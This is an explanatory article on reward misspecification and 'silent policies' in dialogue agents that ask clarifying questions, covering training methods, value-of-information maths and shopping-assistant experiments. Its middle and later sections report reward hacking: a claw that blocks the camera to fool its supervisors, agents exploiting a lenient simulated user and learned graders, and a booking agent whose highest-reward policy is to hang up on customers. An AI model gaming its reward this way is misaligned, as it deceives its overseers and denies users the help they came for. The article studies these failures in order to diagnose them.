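# Reward misspecification and silent policies in dialogue agents that ask questions

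## Agents that ask questions and how they are trained

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with a person to do something for them, such as finding a product or booking a table. Most recent ones run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People rarely give an agent all the information it needs. Suppose a customer in an online shop is looking at two jackets, one grey and one black, and asks the agent, "What size is that jacket?" The agent can ask which jacket the customer means, or it can guess and give the size of one. Guessing is quicker and will sometimes be right. If the agent asks, the customer has to send one more message, but the answer will then be about the right jacket.

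The example is close to a real one. *SIMMC 2.0* (Kottur, Moon and colleagues, 2021) presents 11,244 shopping dialogues set in virtual clothes and furniture shops, with about twenty objects in view on average. *'What are you referring to?'* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and colleagues, 2023) reprints one in which the assistant has pointed out a light grey jacket and the customer has mentioned a black sweater beside it. The customer then asks, "What size is that sweater anyways?" The assistant checks that the customer means the black one, and the customer confirms. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues count about one in ten of the assistant's turns in the collection as clarifying questions.

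Booking assistants face the same choice when a user wants "a restaurant in the centre" and several would do. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) lets its booking agent choose between asking a clarifying question, replying, and sending a request to another program, such as a reservation system. Medical interview agents ask a patient about symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis. *IntentRL* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) classes medical diagnosis as a closed domain, because the symptoms form a fixed list, and contrasts it with its own subject, research assistants that browse the web and write long reports on any topic.

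Coding agents often have a tool for sending the user a question. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), the agent plays a freelancer who inspects a job and any existing code, then questions a simulated client before programming starts. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an agent that instead silently picks one plausible reading of unclear requirements and starts to build. A robot sent to "the store room" in a building that has two can likewise ask for directions or set off without knowing which one is meant.

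A wrong guess wastes much more time in some of these settings than in others. Luo and colleagues point out that a chat user can correct a misunderstanding at once, whereas a research assistant may spend half an hour reading for the wrong report.

### Episodes, actions and rewards

Developers can write rules for when an agent should ask, or they can let it learn from experience. The second approach usually means reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and receives a number for how well it did. Five terms describe the set-up, and the jacket covers all of them:

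- An *episode* is one complete run of the task. It starts with the customer's question and ends when the assistant states a size.
- An *observation* is what the agent has to go on at a given moment: the picture of the shop, the catalogue and the conversation so far.
- An *action* is what the agent does next. Here it can ask which jacket, give the grey one's size or give the black one's size.
- The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. In a language-model agent the model itself is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible reply.
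- The *reward* is the number the agent gets for what it did. A reward function, which the designers choose, produces that number, and training tries to make the total over an episode as large as possible.

*Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes an early agent of this kind, which answers questions about films. Before answering, the agent may ask a teacher one question. A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. If the agent asked a question, the researchers subtract a penalty, which they varied between 0 and 2 to represent the teacher's patience. Whether asking raises the expected reward depends on the penalty and on how often the agent would have guessed correctly without asking.

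Apart from the cost, their reward is an outcome reward, which the program earns for the final result and not for individual turns. The benchmark in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also scores only the last turn. Luo and colleagues instead score each question as the agent asks it.

### What the agent cannot see

In SIMMC 2.0, the assistant has complete catalogue data on every object in the scene, while the customer can only see the scene. So the assistant in the jacket example already has both sizes. It only needs to know which jacket the customer has in mind, and it can't learn that from the picture. Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the agent's observations leave out a fact that determines which action is right.

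Early work on dialogue often used the Markov decision process, which assumes that the agent can see the whole situation. The survey *Conversational Agents* (2022) explains that this model fits conversation badly because an agent can never be certain of the user's goal. The usual replacement is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent works with a belief that assigns a probability to each possible situation.

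In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) show how such a belief should change during a conversation, following Bayes' rule. For each thing the user might want, the agent multiplies the old probability by the chance that a user who wanted it would have said what this user just said. It then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

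A question is useful only if people who want different things would answer it differently. Suppose an assistant thinks a customer is equally likely to want the black jacket or the grey one. It asks, and the customer answers "the black one". If customers who want the black jacket give that answer 95 per cent of the time, and customers who want the grey one give it by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the assistant's belief that the customer wants the black jacket rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If the customer had answered "the nice one", which fits either jacket equally well, the belief would have stayed at 50 per cent.

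A real user could want too many different things to list, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a few guesses at the user's intent, in ordinary sentences, and weight each by how well it fits the conversation. Their test tasks include planning household chores to suit a user's preferences. Luo and colleagues instead use a policy that maps the conversation history directly to the next question, leaving any estimate of the user's intent implicit in the network.

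The two POMDP descriptions also differ on whether the hidden fact, the user's intent, can change during the dialogue. Luo and colleagues treat it as fixed, while *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* allows it to change from one turn to the next, as when the customer loses interest in the black jacket halfway through.

### How training changes the policy

The common way to train these agents is the policy-gradient method. In each episode, the agent chooses its actions at random according to the policy's current probabilities. The training program then compares the reward with a baseline, the reward expected from that starting point. It makes the episode's actions slightly more probable if the reward was above the baseline and slightly less probable if it was below. To do this, it calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to shift each of the model's internal numbers. Over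 many thousands of episodes, these small shifts add up to different behaviour.

This method works without example conversations, but it can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. If the assistant never asks about the jacket, it gets no data on the reward for asking.

Li and colleagues trained their agent with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. One network decided whether to ask, a second gave the final answer, and a third estimated the baseline. They got better results by training the answering network alone for the first half of the run, then training it together with the asking network for the second half. This makes sense because a question earns no reward until the agent can use the reply.

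Recent work mostly uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. PPO, the standard method before it, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead runs the same task several times and uses the average reward of those runs as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per problem, and *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 16.

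Each attempt then gets a score, its advantage:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here is an invented group of four attempts at the jacket task. The customer means the black jacket. The reward is +1 for a correct size and −1 for a wrong one, with no penalty for questions.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asks which jacket, then gives the black one's size | +1 | +0.58 |
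| Asks which jacket, then gives the black one's size | +1 | +0.58 |
| Guesses the black jacket | +1 | +0.58 |
| Guesses the grey jacket | −1 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. With an outcome reward, GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every word the agent produced in it, so everything in the first two attempts, including the clarifying question, becomes more probable. The lucky guess gets the same advantage as each of those attempts, but the average advantage of the two guesses is −0.58, so asking will become more probable over many groups like this one. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

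If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, as when all four guesses at the jacket are wrong, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this tends to happen when a task is far too easy or far too hard, or when the policy's attempts have grown too similar. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) also reports that learning stagnates once the attempts look alike.

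Luo and colleagues and Acikgoz and colleagues both train their question-asking agents with GRPO.

### The simulated user

Somebody has to answer the questions in all these attempts. Paying people to do so hundreds of thousands of times is rarely practical, so researchers use a user simulator, a program that plays the user. In the jacket example, the simulator would store the fact that the customer means the black one and return it if the assistant asked. The reward function would use the same fact to check the final size.

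Simulators vary in how freely they can reply. The one in *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding assistants, matches the agent's question against keywords and uses no language model. *Sherlock Your Queries* (2025) trains an agent, also with GRPO, to find one item among many by asking about it. Its simulator is a language model that sees the item's full description and may only answer yes, no or that it can't answer. Luo and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their program first checks whether a question is repetitive or irrelevant, and a language model writes a reply only if the question passes.

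An agent learns to deal with the user it trains on, and that user may be unrealistic. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a simulated user so cooperative that it answered any vague question, such as whether the user wanted to add anything else, by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon asked almost nothing but such questions. For training, the researchers gave the simulator stricter instructions.

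Li and colleagues checked their simulator against people by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the teacher. They collected about 10,000 training dialogues for each of two tasks. Accuracy was lower than with the simulator, partly because real language is messier and partly because there was less data. The main result held up, with agents that could ask questions doing better than agents that could only answer them. Even so, they found real dialogues measurably better to train on than simulated ones.

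### Rewards that miss what the designers want

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match what the designers actually prefer. Misspecification is therefore a matter of degree, and probably few reward functions are wholly free of it. Reward gaming, which Ngo et al. call reward hacking, is behaviour that earns a high reward by exploiting the mismatch.

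In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described an example in which researchers wanted a simulated claw to grab a ball, and human supervisors judged its attempts through a camera. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which was easier than grasping the ball but looked the same to the supervisors, so they rewarded it.

Misspecification is a fault in the reward function, while gaming is a behavior of the policy. A misspecified reward does no visible harm if the policy never finds the loophole. A policy can also behave badly under a reward with no loophole if training goes wrong in some other way.

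How easily a policy can exploit a reward depends partly on what produces the reward. A few lines of code can check a jacket size against the catalogue, but they cannot easily judge whether a question was worth asking, so Acikgoz and colleagues have a language model grade each question for relevance, clarity and similar qualities. Guo and colleagues used no learned graders for mathematics and coding because they had seen policies exploit such graders in large-scale training. For general requests, they needed a learned model of human preferences, but they used its rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

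## What a silent policy is and when silence is the right choice

A silent policy asks its user no questions, or almost none, even when it needs an answer to do the task. The commercial model Gemini 3 Flash behaved this way in a test reported in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Three models received office tasks with part of the instructions missing, and a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing part. In 100 sessions each, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 52 sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 23.

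Models also rarely ask questions in ordinary chat. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues ran seven language models on real queries to a commercial assistant. When a query lacked important information, the models asked about it less than 11 per cent of the time, and larger models were not clearly better. More reasoning doesn't seem to help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very little once they raised its reasoning effort above the low setting. Newer models ask somewhat more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out requirements when they want information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 per cent of those runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 per cent, and no other model passed 5 per cent.

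These counts can't show how often the silence was a mistake. An agent can complete some of Gulati and colleagues' tasks despite the gap, so even a perfect agent would have stayed silent in some of the 100 sessions.

### Four cases

Suppose the customer asks, "What size is that jacket?" and the assistant gives the size of the black one without checking which jacket the customer means. To find out whether anything went wrong, and what, we can check whether a good question would have earned the assistant more reward and whether it would have served the customer better.

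| Case | Jacket example | More reward from a good question? | Better for the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified silence | Both jackets are a medium | No | No |
| Silence that a misspecified reward makes optimal | The reward function pays for any size, whichever jacket the customer meant | No | Yes |
| Silence from failed learning | The reward function checks the jacket, but the assistant never tried asking during training | Yes | Yes |
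| Empty questions | The assistant asks if the customer needs anything else, or asks which jacket and ignores the reply | Yes | Yes |

A correct final answer doesn't prove that silence was justified, because an agent that guesses between two jackets will be right about half the time. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that pick items on websites, reviewed 78 successful runs up to the moment of choice. Its reviewers recorded whether the agent had received an answer, had enough evidence without one, or had made a lucky guess while at least two possible items still called for different choices.

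Justified silence and silence caused by a misspecified reward can produce identical conversations. Suppose the designers subtract 1.5 from the reward for every question. The assistant is right to guess if customers would rather hear a wrong size than answer a question. But if the designers picked 1.5 only to keep conversations short, guessing maximizes the reward without being what they wanted. We can distinguish these cases only by comparing the reward function with customers' actual preferences.

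Failed learning is easier to check for. Developers can write a simple rule, such as "ask which jacket, then answer", and score it with the reward function that trained the agent. If the rule scores higher than the agent, the reward function did not make silence optimal, and the fault lies in the training. One form of this failure is called information self-locking.

An agent can ask many questions and still have what is effectively a silent policy if those questions are empty. The agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked 609 questions. Only 24 per cent concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent concerned one the user had already stated and 23 per cent concerned no requirement. On information tasks, the agents met the missing requirement in only 10 of the 33 cases where they asked about it. In one example, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said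 2025 or 2026, but the website's data were for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent passed the same task when it worked from the original request and asked nothing.

Whether a policy is silent depends on how researchers count questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts only explicit requests for something the task needs, such as information or permission, and excludes optional follow-ups, so "Is there anything else you need?" counts as silence.

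### The value of information

The value of information is how much the expected reward rises if the agent learns an answer before it acts. The idea comes from decision analysis. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces it to Robert Schlaifer, who measured this value in money in 1959 and, in a 1961 book with Howard Raiffa, as a rise in expected utility.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. They first define the value of acting now, which is the expected reward of the best available action:

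V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

Here θ stands for something the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) is the reward for action a if the user does want θ. The value of a question q is then the average value of acting after each possible answer y, minus the value of acting now:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b after answer y) − V(b)

The agent subtracts the question cost from this figure for each question it is considering. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

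In the jacket example, suppose the assistant earns +1 for the right size and −1 for the wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking a question. The two jackets are equally likely, so a guess earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 on average. If the customer answers truthfully, the assistant always earns 1, so the question raises the expected reward by 1. Subtracting the penalty leaves a gain of 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

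The assistant may already have a good idea which jacket the customer means. If it thinks the black one has probability p, guessing black earns 2p − 1, while asking still earns 0.9, so asking is better only when p is below 0.95.

Customers also make mistakes. If they name the wrong jacket 5 per cent of the time, one answer of "the black one" raises the assistant's belief that they mean the black jacket from 50 to 95 per cent, as before, and asking earns 0.8 after the penalty for asking. A second question is worth nothing, because neither reply would give the assistant a reason to change its answer. If the customer repeats "black", the assistant still gives the black jacket's size. If the customer now says "grey", the belief falls back to 50 per cent, and black is still as good a guess as grey.

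Two further questions would have value as a pair. If each reply is independently 95 per cent reliable, there is a 4.75 per cent chance that both are "grey". The assistant would then switch to the grey jacket and raise its expected reward by 1.8, so the pair is worth about 0.09. That doesn't outweigh a penalty of 0.1 per question, but it would outweigh a penalty of 0.05 if the assistant stopped whenever the first reply was "black". The methods of Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they would miss this value. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

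Many earlier methods chose questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this ignores what the agent will do with the answer. If both jackets are a medium, asking which one the customer means removes all uncertainty about the jacket but doesn't change what the agent should do. In their tests on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty led to 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as their own method, with similar accuracy.

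### When never asking beats always asking

So far the assistant has known that the request was ambiguous. Suppose it can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones, so that it must either ask every time or never ask. Let a be the share of requests that are ambiguous between two equally likely jackets. On clear requests, the assistant is always right without asking.

- Never asking earns 1 on clear requests and 0 on ambiguous ones, an average of 1 − a.
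- Always asking earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on every request.

Never asking is therefore better once fewer than 10 per cent of requests are ambiguous.

| Ambiguous requests | Never ask | Always ask | Ask only when ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

An agent that can't tell which requests are ambiguous can thus learn to stay silent under a sound reward, because silence is the better of its two options. Whether that silence is justified depends on whether the conversation gives the agent signs that a request is ambiguous. If it does, the agent could have learned to use them and earned the figures in the last column.

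In general, the break-even share of ambiguous requests is the question cost divided by what a question is worth on an ambiguous request. With four equally likely jackets, a guess earns −0.5, so a question that identifies the right one is worth 1.5 and the threshold drops to 6.7 per cent. Unreliable answers raise the threshold. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on telling real changes in a user's preferences from tampering with an agent's memory, proves a similar condition. Always asking beats every rule that never asks if the question cost plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the expected loss of the best silent rule. If customers in the shop name the wrong jacket 5 per cent of the time, always asking earns 0.8, and never asking earns more until 20 per cent of requests are ambiguous.

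### Corrections, interruptions and timing

A customer who hears the wrong size can often correct the assistant. Suppose a correction lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as a question, and the wrong reply does no other harm. An assistant that guesses needs a correction half the time, so it earns 0.95 on average, compared with 0.9 for asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran one of their tests with and without such corrections. When users could correct the answer, their agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total. Every other method they tried with the same small model needed more. The argument for guessing first fails when the first action is hard to undo, such as sending the customer a jacket.

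Silence can also be the right choice when the penalty for asking is too high. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game in which the agent asks yes/no questions to identify an animal or a patient's disease. A correct answer is worth 1 point for an animal and 10 for a disease. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.01 per question, their agent scored 8.64 and beat every alternative. When the penalty was 0.20, never asking scored 0 and beat everything else, including their agent, which scored −0.96. If the agent's beliefs were accurate, their method should not do worse than silence on average, so the loss probably comes from errors in the model's estimates. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

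A question may also take a person's time away from other tasks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks that all rely on the same human for help. If an agent searches for a missing fact itself, that person is free to help with the other tasks.

The value of a clarification also depends on when it arrives. In a second experiment, Gulati and colleagues removed the tool for asking and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the work. In tasks that required various software tools, when the goal was unclear and nobody explained it, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40 per cent. An explanation 10 per cent of the way through raised this to 78 per cent, but one 70 per cent of the way through made no difference. When the missing item was a data source, supplying it 90 per cent of the way through lowered success from 33 per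 cent to 25 per cent. Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. This is too strong, because in code repair, supplying a missing rule or limit 90 per cent of the way through still raised success from 56 per cent to 68 per cent.

### An experiment that counts the questions needed

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) opens with the same question about a jacket. It introduces a test in which a program can work out how many questions almost every request needs. The test uses SIMMC 2.1, which updates the SIMMC 2.0 shopping dialogues and lists every object an ambiguous phrase could refer to.

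Each episode starts with a customer's remark about an object. The agent sees the conversation and a list of candidates, with details such as brand, price, customer rating and position in the shop. It does not see colours, so "the grey one" doesn't help it. On each turn it can name one candidate, which ends the episode, or ask about one of eleven attributes, and a script replies with the true value. It may ask up to three questions. The rewards are those of the jacket example, which gives

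average reward = (2 × accuracy − 1) − 0.1 × average number of questions

To find how many questions a request needs, Khebour and Krishnaswamy wrote an oracle, a program that knows the right object. It keeps asking about whichever attribute best splits the remaining candidates until one is left. The test set has 2,483 episodes:

| Questions the oracle needs | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,701 |
| 1 | 550 |
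| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 4 or 5 | 3 |
| Cannot settle it | 12 |

About 31 per cent of the requests are ambiguous. A clear request comes with a list of one candidate, so the agent can tell from the list whether it needs to ask, which makes the test much easier than a real shop in that respect. The "right" object is also partly artificial. For about half of the ambiguous requests, no later turn in the original dialogue identified a single object, so the researchers took the first of two or chose at random.

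All the policies use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and six of them involve no training. In Natural Behavior, the model is instructed only to act as a shopping assistant and respond, while in Direct Answer it is instructed to answer immediately. Ask Once always asks one question, and Ask Until Resolved keeps asking until the model's confidence in a candidate reaches 0.6 or it reaches its question limit. The uncertainty-gated policy asks only if confidence is below 0.6. ProCoT reasons step by step about the ambiguity before deciding whether to ask.

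Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy the oracle's decisions. To give it enough practice with several questions, Khebour and Krishnaswamy added 18,600 synthetic episodes to the 11,082 real ones by changing the candidate lists and the right object. They then trained the SFT model further with each of three reinforcement learning methods, using the reward on real episodes. The methods were GRPO, ArCHer (which adds a network that estimates the value of each whole reply) and BACE (their own method). They ran each reinforcement learning method five times.

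| Policy | Accuracy | Questions per episode | Ambiguous requests with no question | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Behavior | 78.2% | 0.79 | 73.9% | 0.486 |
| ProCoT | 85.5% | 1.91 | 16.5% | 0.518 |
| Direct Answer | 79.2% | 0 | 100% | 0.584 |
| Ask Until Resolved | 88.1% | 1.29 | 0% | 0.633 |
| Uncertainty-gated | 84.5% | 0.44 | 40.2% | 0.646 |
| Ask Once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.684 |
| ArCHer | 97.9% | 0.40 | 0% | 0.918 |
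| GRPO | 98.3% | 0.39 | 0% | 0.926 |
| SFT | 99.0% | 0.43 | 0% | 0.938 |
| BACE | 99.2% | 0.43 | 0.1% | 0.940 |

Ask Once beats Direct Answer, as expected from the threshold when this many requests are ambiguous. The margin is only 0.1 because one question often failed to resolve the ambiguity. On these figures, never asking would do better if fewer than about 16 per cent of requests were ambiguous.

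The untrained model earned a reward of 0.486, less than the 0.584 it would have earned by never asking. It asked questions on 52 per cent of the clear requests but only 26 per cent of the ambiguous ones, and about 87 per cent of its questions ruled out no candidate. The two policies are almost equally accurate, so most of the gap comes from the reward deducted for those questions. The scoring was harsh, though, because any reply that ended in a question mark counted as a question, and nobody had told the model that its task was to identify an object. Of the 368 first replies that counted as questions on the separate development set, at least 234 were offers, such as to add the item to the cart, and 6 asked which object the customer meant. Under *AM-Bench*'s rule, the model's policy would count as nearly silent.

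#### GRPO and the second question

All the GRPO runs kept asking a first question on the test set, but one stopped asking a second after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84 per cent of the episodes that needed more, and its reward was 0.881, below that of the SFT model it started from. The reward function favoured asking again, because with two candidates left, a guess earns 0 on average and a question that separates them earns 0.9. The run is therefore a partial case of silence caused by failed learning.

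One GRPO run may also have been completely silent. On the development set, GRPO asked no question for an average of 20 per cent of ambiguous requests, with a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points across the five runs. One run that never asked and four that always did would give exactly these figures. Khebour and Krishnaswamy do not explain why the same runs show no silence on the test set.

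#### How BACE separates asking from wording

If one network both decides whether to ask and writes the question, correcting a bad decision also changes how it writes. BACE (Belief-Aware Critic with Epistemic tracking) separates these jobs. On every turn, the frozen SFT model writes one possible question and one possible answer. A smaller trainable chooser estimates the reward that each would lead to and picks the one with the higher estimate. BACE also keeps a list of the candidates that fit the replies so far and gives the chooser facts about it, such as how many candidates remain and how likely a guess is to be right.

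Before reinforcement learning begins, BACE trains the chooser to predict how much asking a question before answering will change the reward. At each turn of 150 training episodes, BACE copies the environment and plays out both options twice, answering immediately in one copy and asking first in the other. The difference in average reward estimates the value of the information minus the penalty for asking. The chooser then trains on the rewards of about 11,000 full episodes.

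All five runs ended with almost the same policy, making the same decisions on 2,481 of the 2,483 test episodes. Over 99 per cent of the decisions follow the rule of asking while more than one candidate remains. At these rewards, asking is also the right choice by value of information whenever a question can separate the candidates. In episodes that needed two questions, BACE stopped after exactly two in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for GRPO and 65 per cent for ArCHer. In episodes that needed three or more, BACE used all three questions before answering in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 35 per cent for each of the others.

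BACE leads SFT by only 0.002 and relies on the SFT model for every word. A version built on a weaker SFT model gives better evidence that training the chooser helps. That SFT model had learned only from real episodes and earned a reward of 0.908 by itself. Adding BACE's chooser raised the reward to 0.945 after 2,000 episodes, averaged over three runs.

The separation does not rule out silence. In one of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's much shorter runs, of 310 episodes, the chooser's estimates for asking and answering became almost equal on ambiguous requests, so small changes flipped its decisions. It asked on none of the ambiguous turns after the third round of training, on 84 per cent after the fifth, and on none again after the sixth. It finished with a reward of 0.836 on the development set and did not ask about 22 per cent of the ambiguous requests.

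## Rewards that make silence pay

In the SIMMC 2.1 experiment, the reward favoured asking, and some runs stopped asking questions because training had gone wrong. Other reward functions give silence the highest reward, so better training would produce it more reliably. Designers rarely intend this. They want short conversations, sensible questions or correct answers, but the formula they choose for one of these goals also rewards silence more than asking.

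### Charges for questions and turns

The simplest such formula subtracts a fixed question cost c. With the rewards of +1 and −1 that Li and colleagues gave their film agent, asking pays only if

2 × (accuracy after asking − accuracy without asking) > c

At a cost of 2, the highest they tried, even a question that turned certain failure into certain success would only break even.

The penalty for asking at which an agent earns more reward by staying silent depends on the task. In one task, the teacher misspells words ("Which movvie did Tom Hanks sttar in?") and the agent can check what the teacher meant. In another, the agent's database lacks the answer, and the agent can ask the teacher for it before the teacher repeats the question. A separate experiment without reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of how much asking helps. With misspellings, agents that never asked got 74.2 per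 cent right and agents that always asked got 80.7 per cent, so asking would stop increasing the reward at a penalty of about 0.13. With missing answers, the figures were under 1 per cent and 88.5 per cent, and the break-even penalty is about 1.75.

The agents trained by reinforcement learning behaved much as the formula predicts. Those with missing facts or misspelled questions always asked when the penalty for asking was low, and asked less often as it rose. Those with complete facts and correct spelling had no need to ask in the misspelling task. As the penalty rose, they stopped asking sooner than the weaker agents, whose accuracy dropped as they asked less. Li and colleagues did not measure a real teacher's patience, so the experiment can't show at what penalty silence becomes a mistake. They also ran each setting five times and kept the best model, which would hide a run in which the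 agent went silent by accident.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DialFRED*, used a much smaller charge. Their simulated household robot receives instructions such as "Move to the kitchen table and pick up the knife", sometimes with two knives in view. It can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn, and a program that knows the state of the simulation replies. The rewards are:

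- +1 for completing the task
- −0.01 for each step
- −0.05 for each question
- −0.1 for an invalid question, such as one about an object that has nothing to do with the task.

A valid question is therefore worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points or saves more than five steps. One network asks the questions and another moves the robot. Gao and colleagues first trained the asking network to copy questions that people had chosen, so it could already ask questions when reinforcement learning began.

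| When the robot can ask | Questions per task | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 18.3% |
| Receives every relevant answer at the start | 3.24 | 32.0% |
| Trained, at the start only | 0.37 | 32.7% |
| Trained, every ten steps | 0.36 | 32.4% |
| Trained, every five steps | 0.71 | 33.6% |
| Trained, every step, with lower penalties | 21.39 | 34.7% |

For the last row, Gao and colleagues cut the two question penalties to 0.002 and 0.01 and also let the robot ask after every step, so the lower penalties may explain only part of the increase in questions. The twenty extra questions raised success by only 1.1 percentage points. Under the original penalties, they would have subtracted more reward than completing the task added. People who chose questions for these tasks asked 0.66 per task, close to the trained robot's 0.71, so the original penalties don't seem to have made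 the robot ask too few questions.

#### When hanging up is the best policy

A penalty per turn can do more damage if the agent is able to end the conversation. *Dialogue Strategy Adaptation to New Action Sets Using Multi-dimensional Modelling* (2022) describes a system that loses 1 point per turn, to encourage shorter dialogues. Suppose a booking agent has the same penalty and gains 20 points for a successful booking and nothing for a failed one. If each attempt takes ten turns and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the agent averages −2 points per attempt, so it scores higher by ending the conversation after one turn, which loses only 1 point.

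- Carrying on earns 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2 on average.
- Hanging up at once earns 0.

The policy with the highest expected reward is to hang up on every customer, even though four in ten would have got their table. Continuing the call has a higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above 50 per cent.

The designers could lower the per-turn penalty to less than 0.8. They could also subtract a penalty F whenever the customer ends up without a booking, including when the agent hangs up. Carrying on then earns −2 − 0.6F and hanging up earns −F, so carrying on is better once F is above 5. The 2022 system has a similar but narrower penalty. It loses 25 if it fails to signal a processing problem to the user, so staying quiet about a misunderstanding reduces its reward far more than an extra turn does.

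Some designs have no explicit penalty for asking but discount later rewards, multiplying the final reward by a factor such as 0.9 for each turn before it. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) points out that this stops an agent from asking clarifying questions indefinitely. With that factor and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, asking one question that guarantees success is worth 0.9, so an agent that is more than 90 per cent sure should guess. Discounting can't make hanging up attractive while all the rewards are positive, because even a small chance of a discounted reward is better than no reward. But if failure earns a reward of −1, discounting shrinks that penalty too, and an agent that expects to fail gains by stalling.

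No single penalty for asking questions suits all users. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) notes that some people want a robot to ask as little as possible while others don't mind, so its reward penalises only questions beyond an adjustable budget.

### Penalties for bad questions

Designers who worry about pointless questions often penalise those in particular. Suppose a useful question earns +a, a useless one earns −b, and a share q of the agent's questions are useful. The average reward for a question is then

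q × a − (1 − q) × b

Suppose a useful question earns a reward of a, a useless one incurs a penalty of b, and a fraction q of the agent's questions are useful. Silence, which earns 0, scores higher on average than asking when q is below b ÷ (a + b). If the reward and penalty are equal, more than half the questions must be useful for asking to score higher than silence. If the penalty is three times the reward, more than three quarters must be useful.

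An agent that already asks well can easily meet such a threshold, but an untrained one may fall far short. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's test of an untrained model, about 13 per cent of questions ruled out a candidate. If only those questions count as useful, and the reward a for a useful question equals the penalty b for a useless one, the model would lose an average of 0.74a per question. Asking would earn more than silence only if b were below about 0.15a. With a larger penalty, the model would earn more by staying silent than by asking its current questions, though it might earn more than silence if it learned to ask better ones.

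Gao and colleagues retrained the DialFRED robot with an answering program that ignored half its questions about where objects were. The robot partly switched to asking for directions, and its total fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 questions per task. When the program ignored half the questions about what objects looked like, the total fell to 0.40. The robot had asked few of those questions before, and most of the drop was in other types of question that still got answers. The threshold explains why the robot dropped the unreliable questions but not why it asked fewer of the others, which may just be variation between training runs.

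One approach is to take the decision whether to ask away from the network that receives the penalties. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) does this for questions about images where necessary context is missing. A controller learns to predict whether the system needs that context, and a second network writes the clarifying question. The second network receives +0.5 if its text ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words, and −0.5 otherwise. Further rewards depend on whether the text targets the missing context, avoids rephrasing the user's question and resembles a question written by a person. The second network trains only on ambiguous inputs and must always produce a question, so it can't avoid the penalties by staying silent. Only the controller can choose silence, and these rewards don't train it.

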